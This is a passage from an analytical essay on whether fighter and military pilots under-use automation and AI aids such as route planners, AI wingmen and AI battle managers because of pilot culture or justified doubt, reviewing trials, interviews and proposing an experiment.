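French researchers came closer to measuring under-use directly. *Make automation G.R.E.A.T (again)*, by Donnot, Hauret and colleagues, describes an experiment at the French Air Warfare Center in the early 2020s. One co-author was from the defence company Thales. Four military pilots flew a simulated Mirage 2000 fighter across hostile territory to bomb a target. An AI called PathOptim offered them three kinds of route. Green routes avoided enemy missiles as far as possible, red routes were the fastest, and amber routes were a compromise.

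When new threats appeared during the mission, the pilot had to refresh PathOptim, choose a route and follow it. The researchers inferred trust from these actions instead of asking about it. When PathOptim would have helped, they recorded trust if the pilot used it and under-trust if he didn't. They divided under-trust into "defiance" (refreshing the aid but not following a route) and "distrust" (doing neither). They recorded over-trust if he failed to refresh the aid when he needed to, or if he consulted it about soldiers with rocket launchers, which it could not detect.

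Pilots followed PathOptim's routes for between 62% and 73% of their flying time. The researchers recorded six to 13 events per pilot. Each pilot's trust was appropriate in between 33% and 82% of these events, and the rest were a mix of under-trust and over-trust. For a pilot with only six events, a single different decision would change that percentage by 17 points.

The under-trust the researchers described is close to disuse, but only if PathOptim would have helped. Donnot and colleagues recommended making the aid more realistic, for example by having it route aircraft through valleys instead of over hills. A pilot who refused a route over a hill may have known that the valley would hide him from radar. All four pilots bombed the target and survived, so the researchers can't show that refusing a route made a mission fail.

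Some lapses may also have had nothing to do with trust. PathOptim did not update itself when a new threat appeared, so a pilot busy watching an enemy fighter might have forgotten to refresh it. His lapse would fit the researchers' definition of distrust if he was not following a route, and of over-trust if he was still following an old one. Donnot and colleagues recommended that the aid update itself and give more guidance on how to fly its routes. If those changes removed most of the lapses and refusals, the cause was probably the design of the aid.

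European evidence about AI that flies the aircraft is more about how the software performs than how pilots respond to it. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent in a Gripen E fighter. It manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and advised the pilot when to fire. The companies ran these tests themselves, and the tests could show that the software worked in flight but not whether squadron pilots would choose to use it.

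### What aviators report and what they do

Interviews can show why pilots turn automation off, but not how often they are wrong to do so. *Lessons Learned from Aviators to Support Advanced Teaming and Training* (Scheff, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews of about half an hour each with more than two dozen US Navy and Marine Corps pilots. Between them, the pilots had experience with helicopters, aeroplanes and drones, so the results are not specific to fighter pilots.

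All 11 pilots who had used early automation said it had affected their trust. They blamed systems that were unreliable or behaved unexpectedly, often without explanation. One pilot said people often disable equipment that produces many false alarms in certain conditions. The pilots considered newer systems more reliable and easier to understand, as one would expect if their distrust had come mainly from experience.

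The interviews also contain slight evidence of disuse. Pilots sometimes quickly took back control when automation surprised them, and many later learned they had misunderstood what it was doing. If the automation was working properly, some of those takeovers were probably unnecessary. Search's proposed agent manual is meant to prevent such takeovers. But a pilot who doesn't know why his aircraft is turning may be right to take over, even if he later finds that nothing was wrong.

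Other answers fit less well with the idea that pilots guard their skills from machines. The pilots particularly wanted help with landing a helicopter in blowing dust or on a ship in turbulent wind, where good pilots can show their skill. All of them wanted a human to keep control of critical decisions such as attacking a target, though some who flew newer aircraft were also willing to let automation act under supervision. One pilot was reluctant to let automation take over, but he also disliked other pilots taking control of his helicopter. Scheff and colleagues recommend more training as a remedy, but some of them work for companies that develop training technology and so have an interest in that conclusion.

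US Army researchers Ranes, Vogl and Atchley compared what 17 active-duty Army aviators said about automation with how they used it (*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, 2025). These aviators do not fly fighters. In each of four five-minute trials, they managed four tasks at once on a computer and could hand any of them to automation, which was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

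Aviators who reported more trust did not use the automation more, and its reliability made no significant difference to how much they used it. But they were more likely to accept a prompt to turn it on when their workload was high.

Scores were about one point higher for every additional ten percentage points of time that the automation was on. If the automation caused this improvement and the effect was constant, an aviator who used it half of the time would have gained about five points by using it throughout. That suggests some disuse, but it is not conclusive, because the aviators may have switched the automation on mainly when it was most useful.

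Aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking, the task most like flying by hand, in 51. They handed over communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. If they had been protecting their flying skills, they would probably have kept the tracking. But tracking needs constant attention, so automating it frees a lot of time, and nobody was going to rank them on it in a laboratory.

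### How fighter communities are receiving the technology

Senior officials have given very different impressions of pilots' attitudes. In September 2022 Andrew Hunter, then head of Air Force acquisition, said that "it takes strong leadership support to overcome the cultural barriers" that sometimes arise. Shephard Media's *US Air Force admits more work needed on acceptance of AI-piloted aircraft*, which reported his remark, also offered a simpler explanation, that computers are not known for near-perfect reliability, so fighter pilots would need much more convincing before they flew with AI-piloted wingmen. Hunter was giving an official's view of the programme's history, and he cited no survey of pilots in the published remark.

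By July 2026 Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, was describing enthusiasm for CCAs. According to Military Times, he recalled asking a team developing CCA tactics at Air Combat Command why there was not more resistance. A young fighter pilot replied, "Sir, these things are going to save our lives." This is a second-hand account of one pilot's answer to a very senior official. The pilot was also working on CCAs, so he may have been more favourable to them than pilots in ordinary squadrons.

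His enthusiasm fits Byrnes's argument that fighter culture can accept a robotic wingman, but his reason for wanting CCAs doesn't require much trust in their judgement. An uncrewed aircraft can go ahead of the fighter into danger, and an enemy may fire at it instead. Pilots could therefore welcome these wingmen but use them only as decoys or to carry extra missiles. If the wingmen were capable of more, those pilots would be under-using them without having resisted them.

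Kendall also said that in simulations, pilots with CCAs were easily beating pilots without them and losing no crewed fighters. The side with CCAs has more aircraft, so some advantage is unsurprising. The simulations also don't show whether the pilots used the CCAs as well as they could. But pilots who keep losing to others with CCAs have a reason to want CCAs too.

An earlier trial is a more direct test of whether pilots will resist machines that take over their most prestigious skills. In November 2017, the Air Force tested a system called Death Claw in an experimental F-16. The system automated the last part of aiming a gun, which is keeping the sight on the target. According to Javorsek, it substantially improved performance, and the pilots' comments were all positive.

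If professional identity made pilots hostile to any machine that helps with gunnery, some of the comments should have been negative. However, Javorsek was promoting this kind of automation and did not say how many pilots commented or what they were asked. Test pilots also choose to work with experimental equipment. They may have valued the gunsight in a test without worrying about how their standing would change if every pilot in a squadron had one.

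Trials of AI advisers have produced even less information about pilots' opinions. In August 2025, pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s took directions from StarSage, an AI battle manager, during a joint exercise. Human battle managers normally monitor radar and other sensors from the ground and advise several pilots at once, while StarSage gives each pilot a separate agent. Autonomy Global's *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* reports that StarSage confirmed that enough aircraft had arrived for the mission and described a group of five enemy aircraft, using a simulated sensor feed.

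The account comes mainly from the chief executive of StarSage's maker, Raft, who called the test groundbreaking, and it includes no pilots' opinions. The exercise offered a good way to measure reliance, because a human battle manager monitored each scenario and pilots could ask StarSage to call a human manager. If researchers published how often pilots did so, and whether the human gave better advice, readers could begin to judge whether pilots relied on StarSage too little.

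Another trial could yet show disuse. FlightGlobal reported in January 2026 that 24 students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School had flown a Learjet business jet with and without an AI assistant from Stanford University. The assistant searches manuals and suggests how to deal with a fault. If the researchers know what is wrong in each scenario, they can count how often pilots rejected a correct suggestion. They were still analysing the results when the article was published.

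Some early trials of uncrewed wingmen also showed that a pilot may leave a good machine idle because he is too busy to command it. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot controlled a General Atomics MQ-20 drone from a tablet. According to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, a General Atomics vice president admitted that using a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons is very hard. For a flight in February 2026, the team replaced the tablet with software on the F-22 and a new pilot interface. If a pilot gives fewer orders when using a tablet, an observer might mistake his lack of time for a lack of trust. Scielzo and Lin's participants also used a tablet, so their results may partly reflect the same problem.

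In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, one of the CCAs the Air Force is buying. The pilot gave it broad instructions, and its software worked out how to follow them during manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* quotes the Air Force's secretary and chief of staff on the flight, but not the pilot. Test units, software engineers and an experimental operations unit took part, so the flight does not show how an ordinary squadron would use the aircraft.

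The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032. Ordinary pilots will then have to use them whether or not they would have volunteered, as F-16 pilots had to use Auto-GCAS. Those pilots were cautious at first even though test pilots already trusted the system, so early enthusiasm among CCA specialists is a poor predictor of how squadrons will react. Kendall worries that the Air Force will use early setbacks as an excuse to retreat from CCAs.

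### How much trust has the AI earned?

An AI has to perform well many times before pilots have good reason to trust it. In April 2026 the X-62A, the experimental F-16 that had carried Death Claw, completed 27 intercepts under AI control in eight flights against a crewed T-38. El Cronista attributes these figures to Lockheed Martin, which supplied the infrared sensor that guided the AI. The tests showed that AI could use a real sensor to approach another aircraft.

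The tests leave a lot of room for doubt about the AI's reliability. Suppose it attempted 27 intercepts and succeeded every time. If its failure rate were 10%, it would still have about a 6% chance of completing all 27. Such a record would therefore make a failure rate much above 10% unlikely, but it wouldn't establish that the AI fails less than once in 100 attempts. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Lockheed Martin's published total counts completed intercepts, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it without the number of attempts.

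Javorsek made a similar point about self-driving cars, citing an estimate that a car would have to travel 275 million miles to show it was at least as trustworthy as a human driver. Car companies can put large fleets on the road with humans supervising, but in 2022 the Air Force had only one or two suitable test aircraft. Javorsek wanted to turn whole squadrons of crewed fighters into test aircraft and fly thousands of hours. He also favoured introducing simpler pilot aids first, so that pilots could build trust gradually.

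Simulation can provide many more attempts, but the results may not apply to real flight. In the AlphaDogfight trials of 2020, an AI beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course by five fights to none in a simulator. Javorsek attributed the victory to better aiming and decisions. The result is strong evidence that the AI could beat that pilot under the rules of the simulation, but much weaker evidence that a pilot should let the same software fly his aircraft close to the ground, where a sensor error or an unexpected gust could matter.

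A machine also doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be worth using. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes the Have Remy project, in which pilots handed the X-62A to an AI that tried to evade simulated missiles, while they stood by to take over. Suppose such an AI raised a pilot's chance of surviving a real missile from 50% to 70%, even after allowing for a 2% chance that it would malfunction and crash the aircraft. Refusing to use it in combat would be a serious mistake, but using it on a training flight would expose the pilot to the 2% risk with no real missile to escape.

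The same pilot could therefore be right to refuse the AI in training but wrong to refuse it in war. But if he never uses it in training, he will have little reason to trust it when he needs it. Several of Scheff and colleagues' interviewees said that aviators could learn to trust a system only through continual training with it, and many said that this did not happen often. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article on trust between aviators and AI, aircrew continually assess their colleagues and aircraft, which gives them confidence that both will perform predictably. They have no such experience with a new wingman's software.

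Kendall recommends simulators with real people in the cockpits, because pilots can complete many more trials there than in the air. This would let them see the AI fail without anyone getting hurt, and learn when to overrule it. However, Javorsek warned that testers should expect differences between simulation and reality. Pilots who learn in a simulator how far to trust a wingman may have to relearn it when they fly with the real one.

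## Is culture the cause, or a name for well-founded doubt?

A pilot who has to learn in the air how far to trust a new wingman has a reason for caution unrelated to pride. In any profession, early faults, false alarms, extra work, poor training and tight budgets can also keep a good aid out of use. If these factors explain every recorded refusal, "pilot culture" is only a name for pilots' well-founded doubts.

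### What the rival explanations cover

One argument that the doubt is well founded is that pilots' opinions have followed the equipment's performance. Sabre pilots distrusted the first radar gunsights, and F-16 pilots distrusted the first squadron version of Auto-GCAS. Both systems had faults, and pilots came to trust them as evidence built up that they worked.

Doubt that outlasts a fault can come from slow learning as well as pride. Suppose a pilot who is right 80% of the time on his own has used an aid 50 times, and it was right 30 times, or 60%. Engineers then raise its accuracy to 95%. If he judges the aid by its whole record, he needs about 67 more uses before that record passes 80%. At two uses a month, that takes almost three years, and if he has switched the aid off for good, the record stays at 60%.

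A pilot should start a new tally if he knows that engineers replaced the failed part. A squadron of 20 pilots who shared their results would also reach 67 uses in less than two months. If a squadron knows about the repair and shares its results, lingering doubt is therefore better evidence of wounded pride than it would be in a squadron that does neither.

Parasuraman and Riley consider false alarms a common cause of disuse, and the train crews who muffled their warning whistle show that the annoyance isn't limited to pilots. Engineers can also make an alarm less useful by setting its threshold so that it performs best by itself. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, who found that this setting is not always best for a person and an alarm working together. A crew that complains about an "improved" alarm may therefore be right. But false alarms can't explain why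 a pilot would refuse an aid that gives no warnings, such as an autopilot.

Extra work can explain that. If an aid takes eight seconds to set up and saves two seconds a minute, it saves time overall only after four minutes. A pilot would sensibly use it on a long patrol and ignore it in a one-minute dogfight. He may also fail to notice an aid's benefits. In the multitasking experiment by Ranes and colleagues, Army aviators who used automation more scored higher but did not report a lower workload. A pilot who judged the aid by how busy he felt would make an appraisal error, concluding that it did nothing, even if pride played no part.

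A good aid can make a poorly trained pilot perform worse. Suppose trained pilots identify 90% of contacts correctly with an aid, while untrained pilots identify 75% with it and 80% without it. The untrained pilots are right to leave it off, and whoever failed to train them made the mistake. Culture could still be involved, because an air force spends its limited training time on the skills it values.

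Budgets determine whether a squadron receives an aid, so they can't explain why pilots switch off aids they already have. Budgets do explain well why some aids arrive late, although a low priority can conceal resistance, as with Auto-GCAS.

Professional identity is needed as an explanation only when a pilot refuses an aid that he knows works, that he has learned to use and that saves him effort. None of the older cases clearly fits that description.

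### Riley's pilots and students

In the 1990s, Victor Riley, a researcher at the cockpit automation maker Honeywell, compared pilots with students and found that the pilots used automation more. One would expect the opposite if fighter pilots refuse automation because they are pilots.

*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Riley's experiments. Participants did two simple computer tasks. They sorted characters into letters and numbers, and they kept a marker on a target while random disturbances pushed it away. They could hand the sorting to an automatic system, which was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Riley also varied the workload and the participants' uncertainty, and measured what proportion of them used the automation.

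Only 35% of the students used the automation under normal conditions, and 50% used it when the workload was high. The proportion did not fall after the automation failed. In Riley's follow-on experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout the period when it was failing.

These figures alone don't show that pilots kept using failing automation more than students did. The student figures count everyone who used the automation in a given condition, while the pilot figure counts only those who kept using it throughout the failure. If the same 35% of students had used it before, during and after a failure, the students as a group would have been about as persistent as the pilots. The claim that pilots relied on it more comes from Lee and See's review.

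The students also tended to make the opposite error from the pilots. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, Riley found that students preferred manual control even when it was clearly not the best strategy, which is disuse. A pilot who leaves failing automation on is misusing it, because an automatic sorter that is right 50% of the time does no better than a coin toss, and almost anyone can tell a letter from a number by looking.

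Other pilots have made the same kind of error on a task closer to their work. In a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, which Dzindolet and colleagues also cite, an aid gave some pilots a poor plan for the rest of a flight. Many of them explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

Gawron doesn't say what Riley's pilots flew, but Lee and See describe them as used to automation, which in the 1990s suggests airline pilots. Airline and fighter pilots both answer for an aircraft and train to fly by instruments, but airline pilots share the cockpit with another pilot, usually fly a planned route, and work for companies that may tell them when to use the autopilot. They have also spent thousands of hours with equipment that nearly always works. In civil aviation the usual worry is that pilots rely too much on automation, and Bender (2025) warns that autopilots and flight management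 systems could make pilots complacent and erode their flying skills.

Riley's pilots may have trusted his sorter because their own autopilots had served them well. If so, a fighter pilot whose equipment has often given false alarms could reasonably start out trusting automation less. Riley's result would then support the view that pilots' trust depends on their experience, but it would be weak evidence of how fighter pilots behave.

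It also doesn't count against the more careful version of the identity explanation, which predicts that pilots will resist aids that replace the skills by which they rank one another. Sorting letters from numbers isn't one of those skills. Riley's results, together with the many students who refused a better aid at soldier detection, rule out the simple claim that pilots dislike automation and other people don't, but they can't show what the same pilots would have done with an automatic gunsight.

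### The dispute over drones

The best-known claim about pilot culture is that US Air Force fighter pilots, attached to a romantic image of flying, resisted drones, which had no place for them. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010), a history that begins in the mid-1950s, is the main challenge to this claim. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished*, Ehrhard showed that the Air Force had been unusually active in developing drones and had provided two-thirds of the spending on them.

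Ehrhard's figure is evidence against the claim that the Air Force wanted nothing to do with drones, but a share of total drone spending doesn't show how much it wanted them compared with crewed aircraft. Suppose the Air Force spends $2 billion on drones and $98 billion on crewed aircraft, while the other services spend $1 billion on drones and $19 billion on crewed aircraft. The Air Force then accounts for two-thirds of all drone spending, but it spends only 2% of its aircraft budget on drones, while the other services spend 5% of theirs. Ruling out resistance would require comparing the services' drone spending as a share of their aircraft budgets. Ehrhard was also a special assistant to the Air Force's chief of staff when the study came out, so he was defending the record of the service he worked for.

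His other finding is more useful for separating the explanations. In a talk reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he called interest in drones "a cyclical phenomenon" that rose and then declined. A pilot culture that stayed the same for fifty years can't by itself explain that pattern.

Caitlin Lee, who has led a research centre on uncrewed aircraft at the institute that published Ehrhard's history, gives culture more weight. In an Aerospace America article written with two fighter pilots and a computer scientist, she says American military interest in drones plummeted after the Second World War and again after Vietnam. She and her co-authors blame cultural resistance to replacing pilots, shortcomings in the technology and peacetime budgets, but do not say how much each contributed.

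Pilots' resistance could contribute to such a cycle even if it stayed constant. Drones may be valuable enough in wartime for commanders to buy them over pilots' objections, while in peacetime the same objections may be enough to stop them. If budget cuts alone were responsible, drones should have lost about the same share of their funding as crewed reconnaissance aircraft that did similar work equally well at similar cost. If drones lost a much larger share, resistance would be the better explanation.

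Blair and Helms go further. They want crewed and remotely piloted aircraft to fight as a single force, and argue that the limiting factor is "not technological but cultural". They say this change cannot happen until drone crews find a voice and a place in the wider Air Force. Blair was an instructor pilot on the Predator drone, so he knew the drone community well but also had a stake in its standing.

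War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, makes a similar case about wartime. The Air Force struggled for more than a decade to meet the demand for drone patrols, lost many of its drone pilots and repeatedly fell behind in setting up units. The article grants that these problems had many causes, but argues that the Air Force could mostly have avoided them by fully embracing drones and valuing the people who flew them. This claim about what would have happened under different leaders is difficult to test. Even an enthusiastic air force needs time to train crews when demand rises quickly.

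Some evidence comes from the crews themselves. Byrnes surveyed 114 drone pilots and sensor operators (who work the cameras) to find out why so many were leaving. He identified overwork, a culture openly biased towards traditional aviation, and the institution's reluctance to plan for improvements that crews were trying to make. Some of the answers were emotional, and he had no comparison group of people who flew other aircraft, so overworked crews elsewhere in the Air Force might have complained about their leaders just as much.

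Ehrhard and the critics are partly discussing different things. Ehrhard's evidence concerns money spent on aircraft, while Byrnes's concerns how the service treated their crews, and an air force can buy many drones and still look down on the people who fly them. The evidence for cultural bias is stronger for the treatment of crews than for the purchase of aircraft. None of it shows a fighter pilot refusing an aid in his own cockpit, so even if the critics were right about both, that would establish little about disuse by pilots.

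### Age and nationality

The common expectation that younger pilots accept automation more readily rests mostly on impressions, such as test pilots' expectation that older colleagues would be the slowest to trust Auto-GCAS. Bender names age only as a potential influence on how pilots use automation. Ranes and colleagues list age, gender and ethnicity among the personal characteristics that may affect trust, but an experiment with 17 aviators is too small to separate those influences. In Scielzo and Lin's study of simulated wingmen, older participants were, if anything, slightly more ready to trust technology.

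Age is also tied to the equipment a pilot trained on. A 50-year-old in 2026 probably learned to fly around 2000, long before Auto-GCAS reached the squadrons, while a 26-year-old learned almost a decade after it did. If the older pilot is more wary, the reason may be his age, his longer experience, his higher rank or the poor equipment he started on. A survey taken in a single year can't separate these factors, because they usually occur together in older pilots. Following the same pilots for years would help, as would comparing pilots of the same age who started on different aircraft.

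Claims about nationality have even less evidence behind them. No published study seems to have compared how fighter pilots from different countries use the same aid. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment covered nine countries, but its participants were ordinary adults. A difference between two air forces would also be hard to interpret, because they may fly different versions of an aircraft and train under different rules. Exchange pilots, who serve for a time in another country's squadron, would make a better comparison. If a pilot's habits changed to match those of his hosts, that would suggest the squadron's rules and training matter more than his nationality.

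### When is scepticism justified?

Some people would go further than excusing pilots' doubt and say that an air force should want it. A new aid has no combat record, and its record in simulation may not carry over to combat. Lee and her co-authors say that a simulated training environment "in all likelihood does not reflect the real world" of air combat.

An enemy makes the problem worse because he will try to create the conditions in which the aid fails. Suppose an aid identifies 95% of aircraft correctly in most conditions but only 40% when a certain kind of decoy is present. If decoys appear in 2% of tests, the aid's test score is about 94%. If the enemy uses decoys in half of all engagements, the aid's accuracy falls to 67.5%. A pilot who is right 80% of the time, with or without decoys, would do better to rely on his own judgement once decoys appear in more than about 27% of engagements.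 He cannot tell this from the test score unless the testers report the results with decoys separately.

Campaigns to increase trust can also make pilots' decisions worse. If the air force persuaded the pilot in the friend-or-foe example to follow the aid even in clear air, he would be right less often. He would also override it less often, so the campaign would look successful if the air force judged it by counting overrides.

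These are good reasons to be careful with a new aid, but they also apply to the pilot. His accuracy in the next war is also unknown, and decoys and camouflage fool human eyes too. A pilot who discounts an aid's peacetime record but not his own applies the same double standard as the forecasters in the algorithm aversion experiments.

Uncertainty also doesn't always favour refusal. Suppose a pilot who is right 80% of the time thinks an aid is equally likely to be 60% or 95% reliable. The aid's chance of being right on the next call is then 77.5%, so if he has to choose between its answers and his own, he should choose his own. Now suppose he tries the aid five times in realistic exercises and it is right every time. That would happen about 77% of the time with the better aid and 8% with the worse one, so he should now be about 91% sure he has the better one. The chance that its next answer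 is right rises to about 92%. If he turns down the trials, he can't keep citing ignorance as his reason for leaving the aid off.

Scepticism becomes disuse when a pilot refuses an aid even though the evidence he has, or could easily get, makes it the better choice in the conditions he faces. That evidence has to cover what the enemy is likely to do, and the choice has to take account of how bad each kind of error is. If killing a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, he should fire only when he is more than 80% sure that the aid is right to identify the target as hostile, after allowing for his own disagreement. Holding fire when he is 75% sure is therefore reasonable caution, while holding fire at 95% is disuse.

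A sceptical pilot can also use automation partially. Lee and her co-authors describe an Air Force plan in which pilots could adjust a wingman's autonomy according to how much they trusted it. A low setting would be sensible on the first few missions. But if a pilot knew that the wingman had since performed well at higher settings in realistic exercises and still kept it on the lowest, he would be wasting much of what it could do.

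### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether identity adds anything to well-founded doubt by comparing fighter pilots with similar people who don't fly, such as Air Force engineers or intelligence officers of the same age and education. They share the military's general culture but not the pilots' ranking of skills. The researchers would first ask a separate group of pilots which skills earn respect in a squadron. The pilots might, for example, name aiming a gun but not managing fuel.

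Everyone would then learn both tasks in a simulator. The researchers would adjust the difficulty until each person succeeded 70% of the time unaided, since otherwise pilots might refuse the gunnery aid just because they were better shots. The aid would succeed 85% of the time on both tasks, take equally long to set up and fail with equally serious consequences. Participants would see enough practice trials to learn how good the aid was, then estimate its accuracy and their own. These estimates would show whether a later refusal came from an appraisal error.

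In the main trials, participants would choose whether to use the aid. Colleagues at the debrief would see every participant's final score, and for half of the participants they would also see whether the person had used the aid. Everyone would therefore be accountable for results, and the two groups would differ only in whether colleagues could respect them less for using the aid. The simulator would calculate what the aid would have done even when it was off, which is the information missing from accident records. It would also record what participants did, because how much people say they trust automation is a poor predictor of whether they use it.

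Suppose the percentages who used the aid were as follows.

| | Gunnery, use hidden | Gunnery, use visible | Fuel, use hidden | Fuel, use visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilots | 75% | 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Non-pilots | 76% | 74% | 80% | 79% |

Pilots' use of the automation would fall by 25 points in gunnery and 2 points in fuel management when colleagues could see it, a difference of 23. Non-pilots' use would fall by 2 points and 1 point, a difference of 1. Early faults, workload and lack of training can't explain the 22-point gap between these differences, because the researchers held them equal. The most likely cause would be fear of looking weak at a skill that matters to pilots.

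Other results would support different explanations. If people refused the aid mainly when they underestimated it or overrated themselves, and being watched made no difference, misjudgement would be enough to explain the refusals. If being watched reduced use equally in both groups and both tasks, that would suggest that people in general dislike being seen to need help. If pilots avoided the gunnery aid even when nobody could see, despite accepting that it was better, they might be protecting their self-image or they might enjoy shooting. The researchers would have to interview them to find out which.

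To study false alarms, the researchers could give some participants a warning system whose errors were mostly false alarms and others one whose errors were mostly misses, with the same overall accuracy. They could also vary the set-up time to measure the effect of extra work. They could not test the effect of budgets in a simulator, so they would need records of what the Air Force chose to buy.

The main obstacle is finding enough fighter pilots. If each made one choice about the gunnery aid, the researchers would need about 116 pilots, 58 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 50%. Confirming the 22-point difference between pilots and non-pilots would take more. The study of drone wingmen that found no contagion of distrust had 13 pilots, and the French route-finding study had four. Asking each pilot to make many choices would reduce the number needed, but it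 would give him more chances to guess what the experiment was about, and a pilot who knows that researchers are looking for wounded pride may hide it.
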